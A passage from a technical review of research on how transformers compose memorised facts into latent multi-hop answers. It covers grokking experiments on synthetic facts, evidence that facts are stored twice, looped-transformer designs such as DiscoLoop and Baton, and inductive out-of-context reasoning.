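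*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this case. The researchers taught models unfamiliar facts about real genes, drugs and academic research, then asked questions that required two of the new facts. On the biomedical facts, Qwen 2.5 7B recalled 99.6% of what it had learned but answered only 12.4% of the two-hop questions. When the researchers copied the model's internal state for the question's subject from one layer to another, accuracy rose to 50.4%. Copying a state associated with an unrelated fact gave 19.4%.

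The 50.4% is an upper limit because the researchers chose the layers that worked best. It still suggests that much of the necessary information was present in the wrong layers. But the bridge entities were real, so the models may have had useful states for them before fine-tuning, as they did for Norway but not for Hay.

Dai and colleagues also trained smaller models to make their middle-layer states for the subject more like their later ones. This nearly doubled two-hop accuracy on two Qwen 2.5 models and raised it by about a fifth on two Llama models. When Shi applied the same method to edited facts in Qwen 2.5 7B, the model scored 23%, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. The right remedy may depend on whether the second fact is also new, but the two studies also used different model sizes and training data, which could explain the different results.

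## Which training data make composition general

The experiments with Russ and Hay used models already trained on a large part of the internet. The experimenters controlled the new facts, but not what the models had previously learned about combining facts. Other researchers instead train small networks from scratch on invented facts, so that they know every fact in the training data, how often it appeared, and whether it was ever part of a two-hop question. These networks may not behave like large ones, but their correct answers can't come from memorised web pages.

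Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, designed the set-up that most later studies copy. They created 2,000 entities and 200 relations, all meaningless symbols, and gave each entity 20 random relations to other entities. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 of the resulting single facts, and on two-hop questions with their answers. Each question was written as a subject followed by two relations, as in "Ana, spouse, birthplace". The questions used only 95% of the facts.

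A fact is practised if the two-hop training questions use it, and isolated if the network sees it only on its own. New two-hop questions can combine them in four ways, with these results from Wang and colleagues and two later studies:

| First fact | Second fact | Answers to new questions |
|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | correct after long training |
| isolated | practised | mostly correct after even longer training |
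| practised | isolated | wrong |
| isolated | isolated | wrong |

### Composition long after memorisation

In one run, Wang and colleagues trained the network on 273,600 two-hop questions, about 38% of all the possible combinations of practised facts. After 14,000 steps, it answered more than 99% of these questions correctly but had never got more than 9.2% of new ones right, because it had memorised the answers. After about 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on new combinations of practised facts approached 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. On questions that combined two isolated facts, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

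How fast the network improved depended on the number of two-hop questions per single fact, not on the total amount of data. With 18 questions for each practised fact, about 95% of the possible combinations, the network answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished memorising the training set. Larger networks needed fewer training steps but showed the same pattern.

Patching and the logit lens suggested that, after grokking, the layers up to the fifth found the bridge entity and the later layers used it to find the answer. Before grokking, the state that held the bridge entity had little effect on the answer, so the network was probably linking each question directly to its memorised answer.

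Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much the network has to store. A network that memorises everything stores 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, 313,600 items in total. A network that does two look-ups stores the single facts in its lower layers and, in its upper layers, a second copy of those that serve as second hops, for a total of at most 78,000 items. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that need less storage. When the researchers strengthened the decay, grokking came sooner.

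This also explains the failure on isolated facts. No training question uses an isolated fact as a second hop, so training doesn't cause the network to copy it into the upper layers. When a test question uses the fact as a second hop, the only copy is in lower layers that the forward pass has already gone through.

Results from a second task support this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network to compare two entities, for example by age. Comparison also takes two facts, but the network can look them up in parallel, which it did in its lower layers. After grokking, it could compare entities whose ages it had seen only as isolated facts. The network had therefore learned isolated facts well enough to use them, and failed only when one look-up had to follow another.

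### Measuring whether the network stores facts twice

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, looked for the second copy by measuring how much networks of different sizes could learn. Earlier work had found that a well-trained transformer can memorise about 2 bits of information per parameter (a single weight). If that limit holds, the size a network needs to learn a set of questions indicates how much information it is storing.

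For $N$ people with $R$ relations each, the answer to any question takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, because it picks out one person. The storage needed depends on how the network answers two-hop questions. Here is a simplified calculation for 1,000 people with 17 relations, leaving out their names and other details:

| What the network stores | Bits | Total | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
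| Each fact once | $NR\log_2 N$ | 170,000 | 85,000 |
| Each fact twice | $2NR\log_2 N$ | 340,000 | 170,000 |
| Every two-hop answer | $NR^2\log_2 N$ | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |

Johnston and colleagues trained networks of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on facts about up to 250,000 people. The results were most consistent with the networks storing each fact twice. When the networks could write out the intermediate step, the results came closer to the pattern expected from storing each fact once, which makes sense if a network can reuse the same look-up.

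The fit is only approximate. On single facts alone, these networks stored about 1.6 bits per parameter, not 2. If the two-hop networks stored every fact twice, they held up to almost 2 bits per parameter, more than they should have been able to hold, so they may have stored less than two full copies. Johnston and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to find the bridge entity in the hidden states, but these did no better on networks that composed facts than on networks that had memorised the answers.

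Their tests on new questions agree with the two-copy explanation. One test used a held-out bridge, a person whose single facts were in the training data but who was never the bridge entity in a two-hop training question. In other tests, they kept a person, a relation or a particular fact out of only one position in the two-hop training questions. The networks failed all of these tests and succeeded only on new combinations whose parts had all appeared in the same positions during training.

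The mix of questions can also prevent a network from learning to compose at all. When Johnston and colleagues gave each person four relations instead of 17, small networks used up their capacity memorising two-hop answers and barely learned the single facts. Learning the facts would have greatly improved their performance, but it would first have dropped as they lost some of the memorised answers.

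### The second hop needs its own practice

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, added questions that combine one practised fact with one isolated fact. Their network first memorised the training data, then learned to answer questions that combined practised facts in new ways. Much later, it learned to answer questions that used an isolated fact for the first hop and a practised fact for the second. It never learned to use an isolated fact for the second hop.

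They then tested whether a fact's position matters. They removed certain facts from the second hop of every training question, but kept them as single facts and as first hops. The network failed on new questions that needed those facts as second hops, and did as well as before on the rest. The more often a fact had appeared as a second hop in training, the earlier the network could use it as one, while training on it as a first hop did not help.

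A network trained only on two-hop questions, without separate training on the single facts, also learned to answer new two-hop questions, though more slowly.

The first hop is easier because the network reads from left to right. The single-hop question "Ana, spouse" is also the start of the two-hop question "Ana, spouse, birthplace", so the hidden state after "spouse" is the same for both. Training on the single fact therefore shapes the state that the two-hop question will use. The second hop has no such overlap, because the single fact "Bo, birthplace" contains Bo's name and the two-hop question doesn't.

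An isolated first hop still takes a long time to become useful. Ye and colleagues compared the hidden states for the same bridge entity when different facts led to it. The states were scattered at first. Those from practised facts became alike as the network learned to compose those facts, and those from isolated facts became similar to them later, as accuracy on isolated first hops rose. This happened when 20% of the facts were isolated, but not when 50% or 70% were.

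Johnston and colleagues' networks failed on questions with held-out first hops, even though these questions also put the first relation before the second. The networks were smaller and close to capacity, which may have left no room for the slow third stage, but nobody has tested this.

Ye and colleagues also found that the bridge entity can be readable before the network can use it. While the network was still memorising, the logit lens could already decode the right bridge entity from 92% of the states that practised facts produced. But patching those states into other questions almost never gave the answer that the bridge entity implied. Patching began to work only after the network had learned to compose.

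### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeated the experiment with all four combinations of isolated and practised hops and found the same pattern. After 3.5 million steps, accuracy was above 80% when the first hop was isolated and the second was practised, but almost zero whenever the second hop was isolated. The researchers then asked why the upper layers don't learn a fact when the model is trained on it only in isolation.

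One explanation is that the upper layers don't need to store a fact when the network is trained on that fact alone. When the network reads "Bo, birthplace", its lower layers have found Lima by the fifth layer, and the later layers only have to turn that state into an output. In a two-hop question, the network has only identified Bo by the fifth layer, so the later layers have to find his birthplace themselves, which training on the single fact never makes them do.

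Two results support this. For single facts, a linear function could predict the network's final state almost perfectly from its state at layer 5, so the layers in between did little more than a simple conversion. The prediction was noticeably worse for two-hop questions. In layers 6 to 8, stopping the relation in a single fact from attending to its subject barely changed accuracy, but stopping the second relation in a two-hop question from attending to the position that held the bridge entity reduced accuracy to almost zero.

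The researchers then trained the upper layers (6 to 8) directly on the isolated facts, with hidden states for each subject and relation as input instead of the words. This substantially improved accuracy on questions with an isolated second hop, although no training question had used those facts in a two-hop chain. The upper layers can evidently store the facts, but ordinary training on single facts doesn't put them there.

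Changing how the upper layers work can also make them worse at what they already do. Another version of the network fed the representations of the words themselves into its upper half. Accuracy reached nearly 100% with a practised first hop and an isolated second hop, but only about 4% when both were isolated. With an isolated first hop and a practised second hop, it fell from over 80% to about 6%. A looped transformer uses the same layers for both look-ups, so it doesn't need separate training.

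### How the data requirement grows with more hops

The amount of training a network needs rises steeply with the length of the chain. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 networks on facts linking 500 people through 20 relations such as "instructor". They sampled the training questions at random, so nearly every fact would have appeared in training in the positions where the test needed it, which is the easiest of the four combinations.

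They started with 20,000 two-hop questions and increased the number in steps for longer chains until accuracy on new questions passed 80%:

| Hops | Training questions | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Accuracy rose abruptly, from 6.3% with a million four-hop training questions to 100% with two million. The network needed a smaller share of the possible questions as chains grew longer, but each extra hop multiplied the number of possible questions by 20. On a smaller dataset with ten relations, three-hop questions needed five times the starting amount of data, and four-hop questions needed 20 times.

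The number of possible relation combinations seems to matter more than the number of facts in each chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the network learned to answer four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. This restriction leaves 40,000 possible questions, as many as in the two-hop task.

Networks needed less training data when they started with easier questions. A network trained on two-hop questions, then three-hop, then four-hop, needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less. Yao and colleagues suggest that each stage builds on the look-ups the network has already learned. A pretrained GPT-2 and networks of up to 770 million parameters still needed large amounts of data.

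Longer chains also need depth. In the four-hop network, the first bridge entity mattered most in the first layer, and later bridge entities in progressively later layers. Yao and colleagues proved that, for some sets of relations, a transformer with $L$ layers can answer $k$-hop questions only if

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH},$$

where $p$ is the number of bits used for each value, $d$ is the width of the hidden state and $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that where the network attends doesn't depend on which entity the question names. The bound shows that the requirement grows with $k$, but it is very loose. For the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit values, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound has no practical effect on a four-hop question.

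### A hundred thousand people with friends and enemies

Karmim and colleagues tested whether composition depends on practice when the facts are stated in ordinary sentences. They invented 100,000 people and gave each one a friend, an enemy and six attributes, including a birthday, a university and an employer. They split the people into two groups of 50,000 and chose each person's friend and enemy from that person's own group.

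The networks were pretrained on biographies of everyone, but on composed text about only one group. The other 50,000 people were held out as bridges and never appeared in composed text in any other role. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on questions about three quarters of the composed group and tested them on the remaining quarter and the held-out group.

Without composed text, a network got 97% of the single facts right but only about 1% of the two-hop questions. The researchers then tried nine ways of adding text about the composed group. They varied whether the text used sentences or structured triples, and whether it named the bridge entity. These are some of the results on two-hop questions:

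| Added text | Composed group | Held-out group |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 1% |
| Composed sentences that name the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Composed sentences that omit the bridge | 54% | 1% |
| Composed triples that omit the bridge | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and triples, with and without the bridge | 76% | 1% |

Sentences that name the bridge, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", probably didn't help on their own. "Delia Crane" is already in the input when the network predicts "Ashford", so the network can use the single fact of her birthplace. If the sentence leaves out her name, the network has to predict "Ashford" from "Marcus Halloway's friend".

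None of the nine formats raised two-hop accuracy on the held-out group above 2%. In some of them, the composed text took up so much of the training that the network forgot many of the held-out group's single facts, and its accuracy on these fell as low as 37%. Forgetting can't explain the failure, because the held-out group still scored 0% when Karmim and colleagues counted only questions whose two single facts the network knew. They repeated the experiment with a network built like Llama 3. When trained with composed triples that omitted the bridge, it got 99% of the held-out group's single facts right but only 1% of the group's two-hop questions.

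The 76% for the composed group is weaker evidence of composition than it looks, because the composed text included the people in the test. Fine-tuning hadn't used the questions about them, but a network that had read where Marcus Halloway's friend was born could simply remember it. In all six formats that worked, the network also did worse on two-hop questions for which it knew both single facts than on two-hop questions overall. In the best format, it answered 60% of the former and 76% overall. A network that was chaining the facts should do better when it knows both of them. However, the two sets of figures may not come from exactly the same runs. Karmim and colleagues themselves suspect that the network learned associations about particular people and not a general method.

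### Practice without composed examples

Karmim and colleagues concluded that a network must see individuals in composed text before it can compose facts about them. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, found an exception when they reused the symbols of Wang and colleagues and changed only how the training data presented single facts.

In the question "Ana, spouse, birthplace", the network holds its information about Ana's spouse, Bo, at the second position, where it read "spouse", and looks up his birthplace at the third. Venuto and Venuto added a second version of every single-hop fact to the training data, with a placeholder in front, as in "placeholder, Bo, birthplace". This put Bo and his birthplace in the positions they would have in the second hop. The network trained on two-hop questions about practised facts, but never on any that used isolated ones.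 It eventually answered questions made from two isolated facts with 100% accuracy.

The new format had to include both practised and isolated facts. When it included only isolated facts, the network couldn't compose them. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practised facts connect the new format to the two-hop questions, so the network treats isolated facts the same way. When only some of the isolated facts appeared in the new format, the network partly succeeded. Without any two-hop questions in the training data, it failed even on practised facts.

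Identity bridges, the name-repeating examples that had made composition possible in simpler experiments, did not help at all when there were 20 relations and no two-hop training questions.

The full success came from a small dataset of 200 entities and 20 relations, with only about 200 questions made from two isolated facts. With 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy was still rising but had not reached 100% when training stopped. The placeholder also depends on the fixed format of the questions, and ordinary sentences have no equivalent. Still, the result shows that an ordinary transformer can compose isolated facts if the training data prepare them for the second hop, whether through composed text or in another way.

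### Why large models do better on real facts

These small networks almost never compose facts that they have seen only in isolation, yet Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions. One explanation is that famous facts rarely appear only in isolation. When a text mentions "the president's wife" and then states a fact about her, it gives a model a training example with that fact as the second hop. The results from small networks predict that a model will succeed if it has seen enough of these examples. Ye and colleagues assume that composed chains are more common than isolated facts in real pretraining data, but they did not measure this.

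The fine-tuning experiments of Balesni and colleagues fit this explanation quite well. Their models couldn't combine two invented facts, which are both isolated. The models sometimes succeeded when an invented fact was followed by a real one, where the first hop is isolated but the second has probably had practice. In small networks, isolated first hops become useful only after very long training, so a short period of fine-tuning might leave them in the condition Shi found, where the description of a bridge entity doesn't produce the state that the second look-up needs.

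When Feng and colleagues taught the larger model OLMo 7B a new second hop, such as the name of a city's mayor, it had some success using it, whereas small networks fail. Perhaps pretraining on varied text leads a model to store new facts in more than one place, as the placeholder format may have done in Venuto and Venuto's work.

The failures persisted at every network size these researchers tried, even though a larger network has more layers in which to complete a second look-up and more room for extra copies of facts. In Karmim and colleagues' experiments, two-hop accuracy for the held-out group was 1% at both 124 million and 774 million parameters. Ye and colleagues' network with 1.5 billion parameters went through the same three stages, with less stable results in the last one. All of these networks are small compared with the best commercial models. The most useful evidence about larger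 models is that GPT-4o also scored at chance when combining two invented facts. Size alone wasn't enough there, though it may still help a model benefit from practice.

The remaining explanation is that large models saw the answers in training. Co-occurrence surely inflates some scores and may account for much of the success in Karmim and colleagues' composed group. But it can't easily explain why models correctly answer chains as odd as Greenblatt's, or why swapping the bridge entity inside a Claude model changed its answer.

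Co-occurrence may also help a model learn to compose. An article that mentions Ana's spouse, Bo, and his birthplace reveals the answer to one question about Ana, but it could also give the model practice in using Bo's birthplace as a second hop, which might help with a question about Bo's employer or his sister. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts co-occurring in natural text can replace deliberately composed examples. Their results give some reason for doubt, because most articles would name the bridge entity, Bo, and composed sentences that named the bridge entity didn't help on their own.

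The explanations predict different patterns of success. If practice matters most, accuracy should depend on how often the second fact has followed a description of its subject, whichever first fact leads to it. If memorised answers matter most, accuracy should depend on how often the question's subject and answer have appeared together. If scale is enough, a large model should do about equally well on any two facts it knows. The large difference between countries and years as bridge entities in SOCRATES is evidence against scale alone, but it doesn't distinguish practice from memorisation. To do that, researchers would have to count both kinds of exposure in a large model's pretraining data. They could make a first attempt with small models, using the Wikipedia passages that Gottesman and colleagues labelled.

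## Networks that run the same layers twice

A looped transformer sends its hidden states through the same layers again, so it shouldn't need the second copy of each fact that an ordinary transformer has to store.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, use the simplest version. Let $h^{(0)}$ be the embeddings of the input tokens, the lists of numbers that represent them before the first layer, and let $f_\theta$ be a block of layers with weights $\theta$. The network computes

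$$h^{(r+1)} = f_\theta(h^{(r)}), \qquad r = 0, \dots, R-1,$$

and predicts the next token from $h^{(R)}$. Four layers run twice do as much computation as eight ordinary layers, with half as many layer weights.

Given the question "Ana, spouse, birthplace", the layers find Ana's spouse, Bo, at the word "spouse" in the first loop. In the second loop, attention carries this result to the word "birthplace", where the same layers find Bo's birthplace, Lima, using the weights that already answer "Bo, birthplace". This should work only if the state that the first loop leaves at "spouse" is similar enough to the embedding of "Bo" for the layers to treat it the same way.

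### Success with isolated facts

Kohli and colleagues trained four-layer networks on a dataset with the same design and size as Wang and colleagues' dataset. A network that ran its layers once never learned to combine two isolated facts, and neither did an ordinary eight-layer network. A four-layer network that ran its layers twice learned to do this after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and one that ran them four times learned after about 2,000. The network first memorised the training questions, then learned to combine practised facts in new ways, and finally learned to combine isolated facts.

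*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a similar success for an eight-layer network whose upper four layers share their weights with the lower four. The researchers also trained a Llama-style network, and repeated the test with sentences based on Wikidata:

| Network and data | Isolated first hop, practised second | Practised first hop, isolated second | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, symbols | 97% | 97% | 84% |
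| Llama style, symbols | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2 style, sentences | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama style, sentences | 98% | 74% | 62% |

Without shared weights, the GPT-2-style network scored almost zero on symbols in the last two columns. The exact scores are less certain because an appendix gives about 60% for two isolated facts, while the table gives 84%. Depth also matters. A looped network with only four layers in total reached about 10%.

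Sharing weights made the network's state for a bridge entity at layer 5, where the second half begins, resemble its state for the entity's name at layer 1. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for states that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.81 in the looped network and about zero in the ordinary one. Shi's training method used a penalty to produce a similar match in pretrained models, but here the match arose because the same weights had to process both states.

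### Longer chains than in training

A looped network can also run more loops when it answers than it did in training. Kohli and colleagues tested whether this lets it follow longer chains, using practised facts about 200 entities. They began with two-hop questions and added a hop whenever accuracy on new questions passed 95%. One network needed 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four hops, then relatively few more to reach 19 hops.

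A network trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 hops. It failed on longer chains when it ran eight loops, but with extra loops it could follow chains of up to 24 hops. Networks trained with more loops had also seen longer chains, so the researchers trained several networks on the same data, with chains of at most 12 hops. With extra loops at test time, the network trained with six loops reached 14 hops and the one trained with eight reached 19.

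Too many loops make the answers worse, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. The network's margin between the right answer and the strongest wrong one grows at first, then shrinks as the loops continue. Varying the number of loops during training slowed this decline.

The figures above come from a dataset that Kohli and colleagues rebuilt to remove a shortcut. In the earlier version, the end of a long chain nearly determined the answer, wherever the chain began. Networks trained on that version with chains of up to 40 hops still did well at 80, which seemed a much stronger result, but patching showed that their answers depended mostly on the last few relations. In the rebuilt dataset, no relation leads from two different entities to the same one.

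### A bridge entity that the second loop can't read

In the two-hop data of Kohli and colleagues, an entity with an isolated fact could still serve as a bridge through its other facts. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set a harder test with two separate worlds of 500 entities each. The network learned all the single facts in both worlds, but its two-hop training questions came only from the first, so every bridge entity in the second was a held-out bridge. The network also trained on two composed questions per fact in the first world, compared with about seven in the data of Kohli and colleagues.

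A plain looped transformer correctly answered 71% of new questions about the first world but only 8% of those about the second. Yet in both worlds, it had identified the right bridge entity with near certainty after one loop. The state that held this entity had a cosine similarity to the entity's embedding of only 0.33 in the first world and 0.27 in the second.

To find out whether this mismatch caused the failures, Fu and colleagues changed the state between the loops, without any further training:

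$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\, e_b$$

Here $h$ is the state at the first relation, $e_b$ is the rescaled embedding of the entity that the network considers most likely, and $\alpha$ sets how much of $e_b$ to mix in. Accuracy on held-out bridges rose from 8% to 26% with $\alpha = 0.1$, and was close to 100% in both worlds with $\alpha$ at about 0.5. The second loop could evidently do the look-up once it had a readable input.

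Their DiscoLoop design builds this step into the network. Between loops, it turns the state at each position into probabilities for the next token, averages the token embeddings weighted by those probabilities, and adds the result to the state. Fu and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy in both worlds. In a version with English sentences such as "Finley's teacher's wife is Charlie", DiscoLoop correctly answered about 95% of the questions with held-out bridges.

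### What happens when the network predicts every token

Kohli et al. and Fu et al. trained their networks on these symbolic tasks to predict only the answer, while language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested both kinds of training on two worlds like those of Fu et al. They wrote the facts as short sentences, such as "Ana 's spouse is Bo" and "Ana 's spouse 's birthplace is Lima".

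A plain looped transformer, an ordinary eight-layer transformer and DiscoLoop all failed, never answering more than 1.2% of the questions with held-out bridges under either kind of training.

DiscoLoop failed in all 32 of Zhang and Chen's runs, including those in the original symbolic format, which conflicts with the result of Fu and colleagues. Zhang and Chen's networks memorised the training answers in the first loop and copied them in the second. When the researchers replaced the embedding added at the answer position with that of a wrong entity, the network answered every test question with that entity. When they trained DiscoLoop in the original format without adding anything at that position, it reached 97% and 100% accuracy in two runs. Fu and colleagues don't give the model size or training settings for this task, and Zhang and Chen don't know why the original runs avoided copying.

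The plain looped network may have failed because it trained on too few composed sentences. With that number doubled to four per fact, and with training on answers only, it answered every kind of question about familiar bridges correctly but never more than about 7% of those with held-out bridges. Plain loops had succeeded with about seven composed questions per fact in Kohli and colleagues' work and about 13 in Wang and colleagues' work.

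Zhang and Chen then designed a family of looped networks called Baton, which succeed with only two loops. Between the loops, Baton converts a prediction at each position into a token embedding and puts it in a separate slot. Later positions can read this slot during the second loop, so the position that must produce "Lima" receives something close to the embedding of "Bo".

The variants differ in where the prediction comes from. Baton-H uses the ordinary hidden states. Baton-Q and Baton-Q₀ use an extra set of states that all start from the word "is", as if the network had to complete "Ana 's spouse is". Training never requires these extra states to predict anything themselves. These are the average scores on held-out bridges, at their peak and at the end of training:

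| | Trained on answers: peak | End | Trained on every token: peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q | 85% | 29% | 69% | 12% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99% | 99% | 78% | 49% |

### Three conditions for success

Zhang and Chen explain these differences with three conditions, and tested each by changing one thing in one variant.

Both hops must use the computation that answers single facts. Baton-H breaks this condition when it is trained on every token. Its state after "Ana 's spouse 's" should identify Bo, but it is trained to predict the next word, "birthplace". Removing this one target from training raised average peak accuracy from 0% to 93%, although accuracy then fell to 6%.

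The bridge entity must also enter the second hop as a token embedding. Zhang and Chen predicted that Baton-Q₀ would fail if it passed on a hidden state instead, and they tested this. With training on answers only, the change reduced final accuracy on questions with held-out bridges from 99% to 2%. The changed model still found the right bridge entity for at least 99.9% of these questions, and it correctly answered 92% of questions with familiar bridges.

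Finally, the answer position must not have access to an answer the network worked out in the first loop. If it does, the network may copy that answer, and training then no longer strengthens the look-up that a second hop needs. In Baton-Q, a slot already contains "Bo" when the network has to complete "Ana 's spouse is". By the end of training on answers, the network was copying nearly all its single-fact answers about the second world from this slot. Hiding the slot raised final accuracy on two-hop questions from 29% to 80%.

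The researchers developed the conditions partly from failures they had already seen, so the best evidence for the conditions is the prediction about hidden states. The conditions also leave some failures unexplained. With rotary position encoding, which Llama models use to track word order, Baton-H and Baton-Q₀ lost some accuracy even when trained only on answers.

### Why the ability fades

Baton-Q₀ meets all three conditions and still gets worse when it trains on every token. Its final accuracy ranged from 14% to 86% over six runs. One possible cause is memorisation. After "Ana 's spouse 's", the sentence could continue with any of the ten relations of Ana's spouse, Bo, but the training data contain only about two of them for each opening like this, and a network can reduce its loss by memorising which two.

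Zhang and Chen could separate this effect from the rest because they had generated all the data. For a network that assigns probabilities $q$ to the next token, the training signal is

$$q - e_y = (q - p_{\text{ref}}) + (p_{\text{ref}} - p_{\text{train}}) + (p_{\text{train}} - e_y).$$

Here $e_y$ gives probability 1 to the token that came next, and $p_{\text{train}}$ contains the frequencies of possible next tokens in the training data. $p_{\text{ref}}$ contains the probabilities from a predictor that knows the relevant facts and treats all entities alike. The middle term pushes the network to learn chance patterns in this particular dataset, and the last term is the noise from individual examples.

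The researchers removed these terms by changing what the network had to predict. Removing the noise raised average final accuracy from 49% to 73%. Removing both terms raised it only to 58%, so memorising chance patterns in the dataset can't be the whole cause.

With both terms gone, final accuracy stayed at 99% when Zhang and Chen also stopped training the network to predict the second relation, such as "birthplace" after "Ana 's spouse 's". With ordinary training on all the other tokens, removing that target raised final accuracy only to 61%. Learning to predict which of Bo's attributes a sentence will mention seems to interfere with looking up that attribute, though nobody knows how. During the decline, the network still recalled every individual fact about the second world and usually found the right bridge entity. Inserting the correct bridge entity recovered at most 18 percentage points,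 so most of the damage was in the second hop. This could be a problem for language models, because ordinary text often mentions a person and then one of that person's attributes.

### Making ordinary networks compose

Training data can also bring the two forms of a bridge entity together without loops. Identity bridges do this by training the network on a zero-hop task, such as repeating the name "Bo". In the original experiments, networks trained on these examples and single facts, but not on two-hop questions. GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Gemma-style networks answered nearly every two-hop question when there was one possible first relation. Accuracy fell as the number of possible first relations rose to nine.

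Lin, Chen and Xu have changed their account of why this works. *Identity Bridge*, the first version of their paper, described a "shared latent memory". The revised version, *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, calls the result a shortcut from the subject to the answer.

They derive the shortcut in a one-layer network that adds up the scores each input token gives to each possible output. Training on "Bo" and on "Bo, birthplace" makes the token "Bo" give high scores to both "Bo" and "Lima". Training on "Ana, spouse" makes "Ana" give a high score to "Bo". Gradient descent tends to produce a simple table of scores in which similar rows share structure, so "Ana" also acquires a higher score for "Lima". The network has combined the facts in its weights during training and answers without a second look-up. This may be why extra relations cause trouble,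 since a link from "Ana" alone can't determine which of several answers is correct.

The researchers found signs of such links in pretrained models too. They fine-tuned the models on single facts, then tested them with prompts that left out the word "author", such as "the novel was born in the city of". Models that could answer the full question still gave the author's birthplace a higher probability than before fine-tuning.

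The placeholder format of Venuto and Venuto also lets an ordinary network combine isolated facts, but only by training its upper layers on every fact, whereas a looped network can reuse what its layers have already learned.

Another approach is to train the intermediate steps directly. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a question a few tokens at a time. A small added module turns the model's late-layer states into a short thought in words. A second module compresses that thought into a state, which the model adds to the next few tokens near its first layer. So a bridge entity found late in the network can return to the early layers, as it does in a loop.

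On one two-hop test, small Qwen 2.5 models trained this way scored 54.9%, compared with 54.8% for models that wrote out a chain of thought and 33.5% for those that answered directly. The models trained this way were about 1.2 times as fast as the chain-of-thought models. The method is only partly latent composition, because the model generates words for its intermediate steps, though these never enter its context. The method also needs training examples that mark where each step becomes possible.

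### Large models and ordinary text

None of these experiments shows that looping helps a large model trained on ordinary text to compose isolated facts. Fu and colleagues came closest when they trained three looped models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of web pages and mathematics. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven standard benchmarks, against 49.3% for a plain looped model. But these benchmarks don't test held-out bridges, and the comparison didn't include a model without loops.

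Kohli and colleagues caution against applying their results to large models, because their networks were trained only on rigid sequences of symbols. They also cite mixed evidence from Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. One study found little sign of latent reasoning in its hidden states, while another found that the states that led to correct answers could be distinguished from those that led to wrong ones.

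GPT-6 Astra's long chains are consistent with a benefit from looping, but most of the facts in them are well known, and its training data may have combined them in other ways. A better test would train a looped model and an ordinary one on the same natural text, including facts about invented people that each appear separately. Researchers would have to test both models throughout training, since Baton-Q₀ shows that a network can learn to compose such facts and later lose much of the ability.

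## Inferring a hidden value from scattered training examples

In the experiments with Russ and Hay, each fact the model needed was stated in a training document. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues studied inductive out-of-context reasoning, which requires a model to infer a value that isn't stated in any training document.

They define a task by a hidden value $z$ and two functions that generate text from it. One function, $\varphi_T$, produces the training documents, and the other, $\varphi_E$, produces the test questions:

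$$d_1, \dots, d_n \sim \varphi_T(z), \qquad Q \sim \varphi_E(z).$$

The model trains on the documents $d_1, \dots, d_n$ separately. It then answers the questions $Q$ without any of those documents in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning. The questions differ in form from the documents and require knowledge or skills from pretraining. For example, if $z$ is the fact that "City 50337" means Paris, the documents might give the city's distance from other places, and a question might ask what people eat there. A model that had memorised every distance still couldn't answer that question unless it had also worked out that the city was Paris.

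The study used five tasks:

| Task | Example of a hidden value | Content of one document | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | its distance or direction from another city | 25,225 |
| Coins | a coin lands heads 80% of the time | one flip | 6,000 |
| Functions | $f(x) = \lfloor x/3 \rfloor$ | one output of a named function | 96,000 |
| Mixture of functions | the pair $x-1$ and $3x$ | three inputs and outputs of an unnamed function | 6,000 |
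| Parity | eight variables, each 0 or 1 | whether a sum of some of them is odd or even | 32,000 |

### Finding Paris from distances

In the locations task, the hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Treutlein and colleagues gave each one a random number as its name and compared it only with 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't identify it from nearby cities. For each known city, the model saw the distance in five phrasings and the compass direction in five more. This gave 5,000 statements per hidden city, and comparisons among the hidden cities added another 45.

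One distance isn't enough to identify a city, because a place 6,500 km from Nairobi could be anywhere on a circle around it. If the place is also 6,600 km from Delhi, it must be at one of the two points where the circles around Nairobi and Delhi cross. One is in Paris and the other is in the southern Indian Ocean. The distance to Toronto shows which one it is, because Paris is 6,000 km from Toronto and the point in the ocean is more than 18,000 km away.

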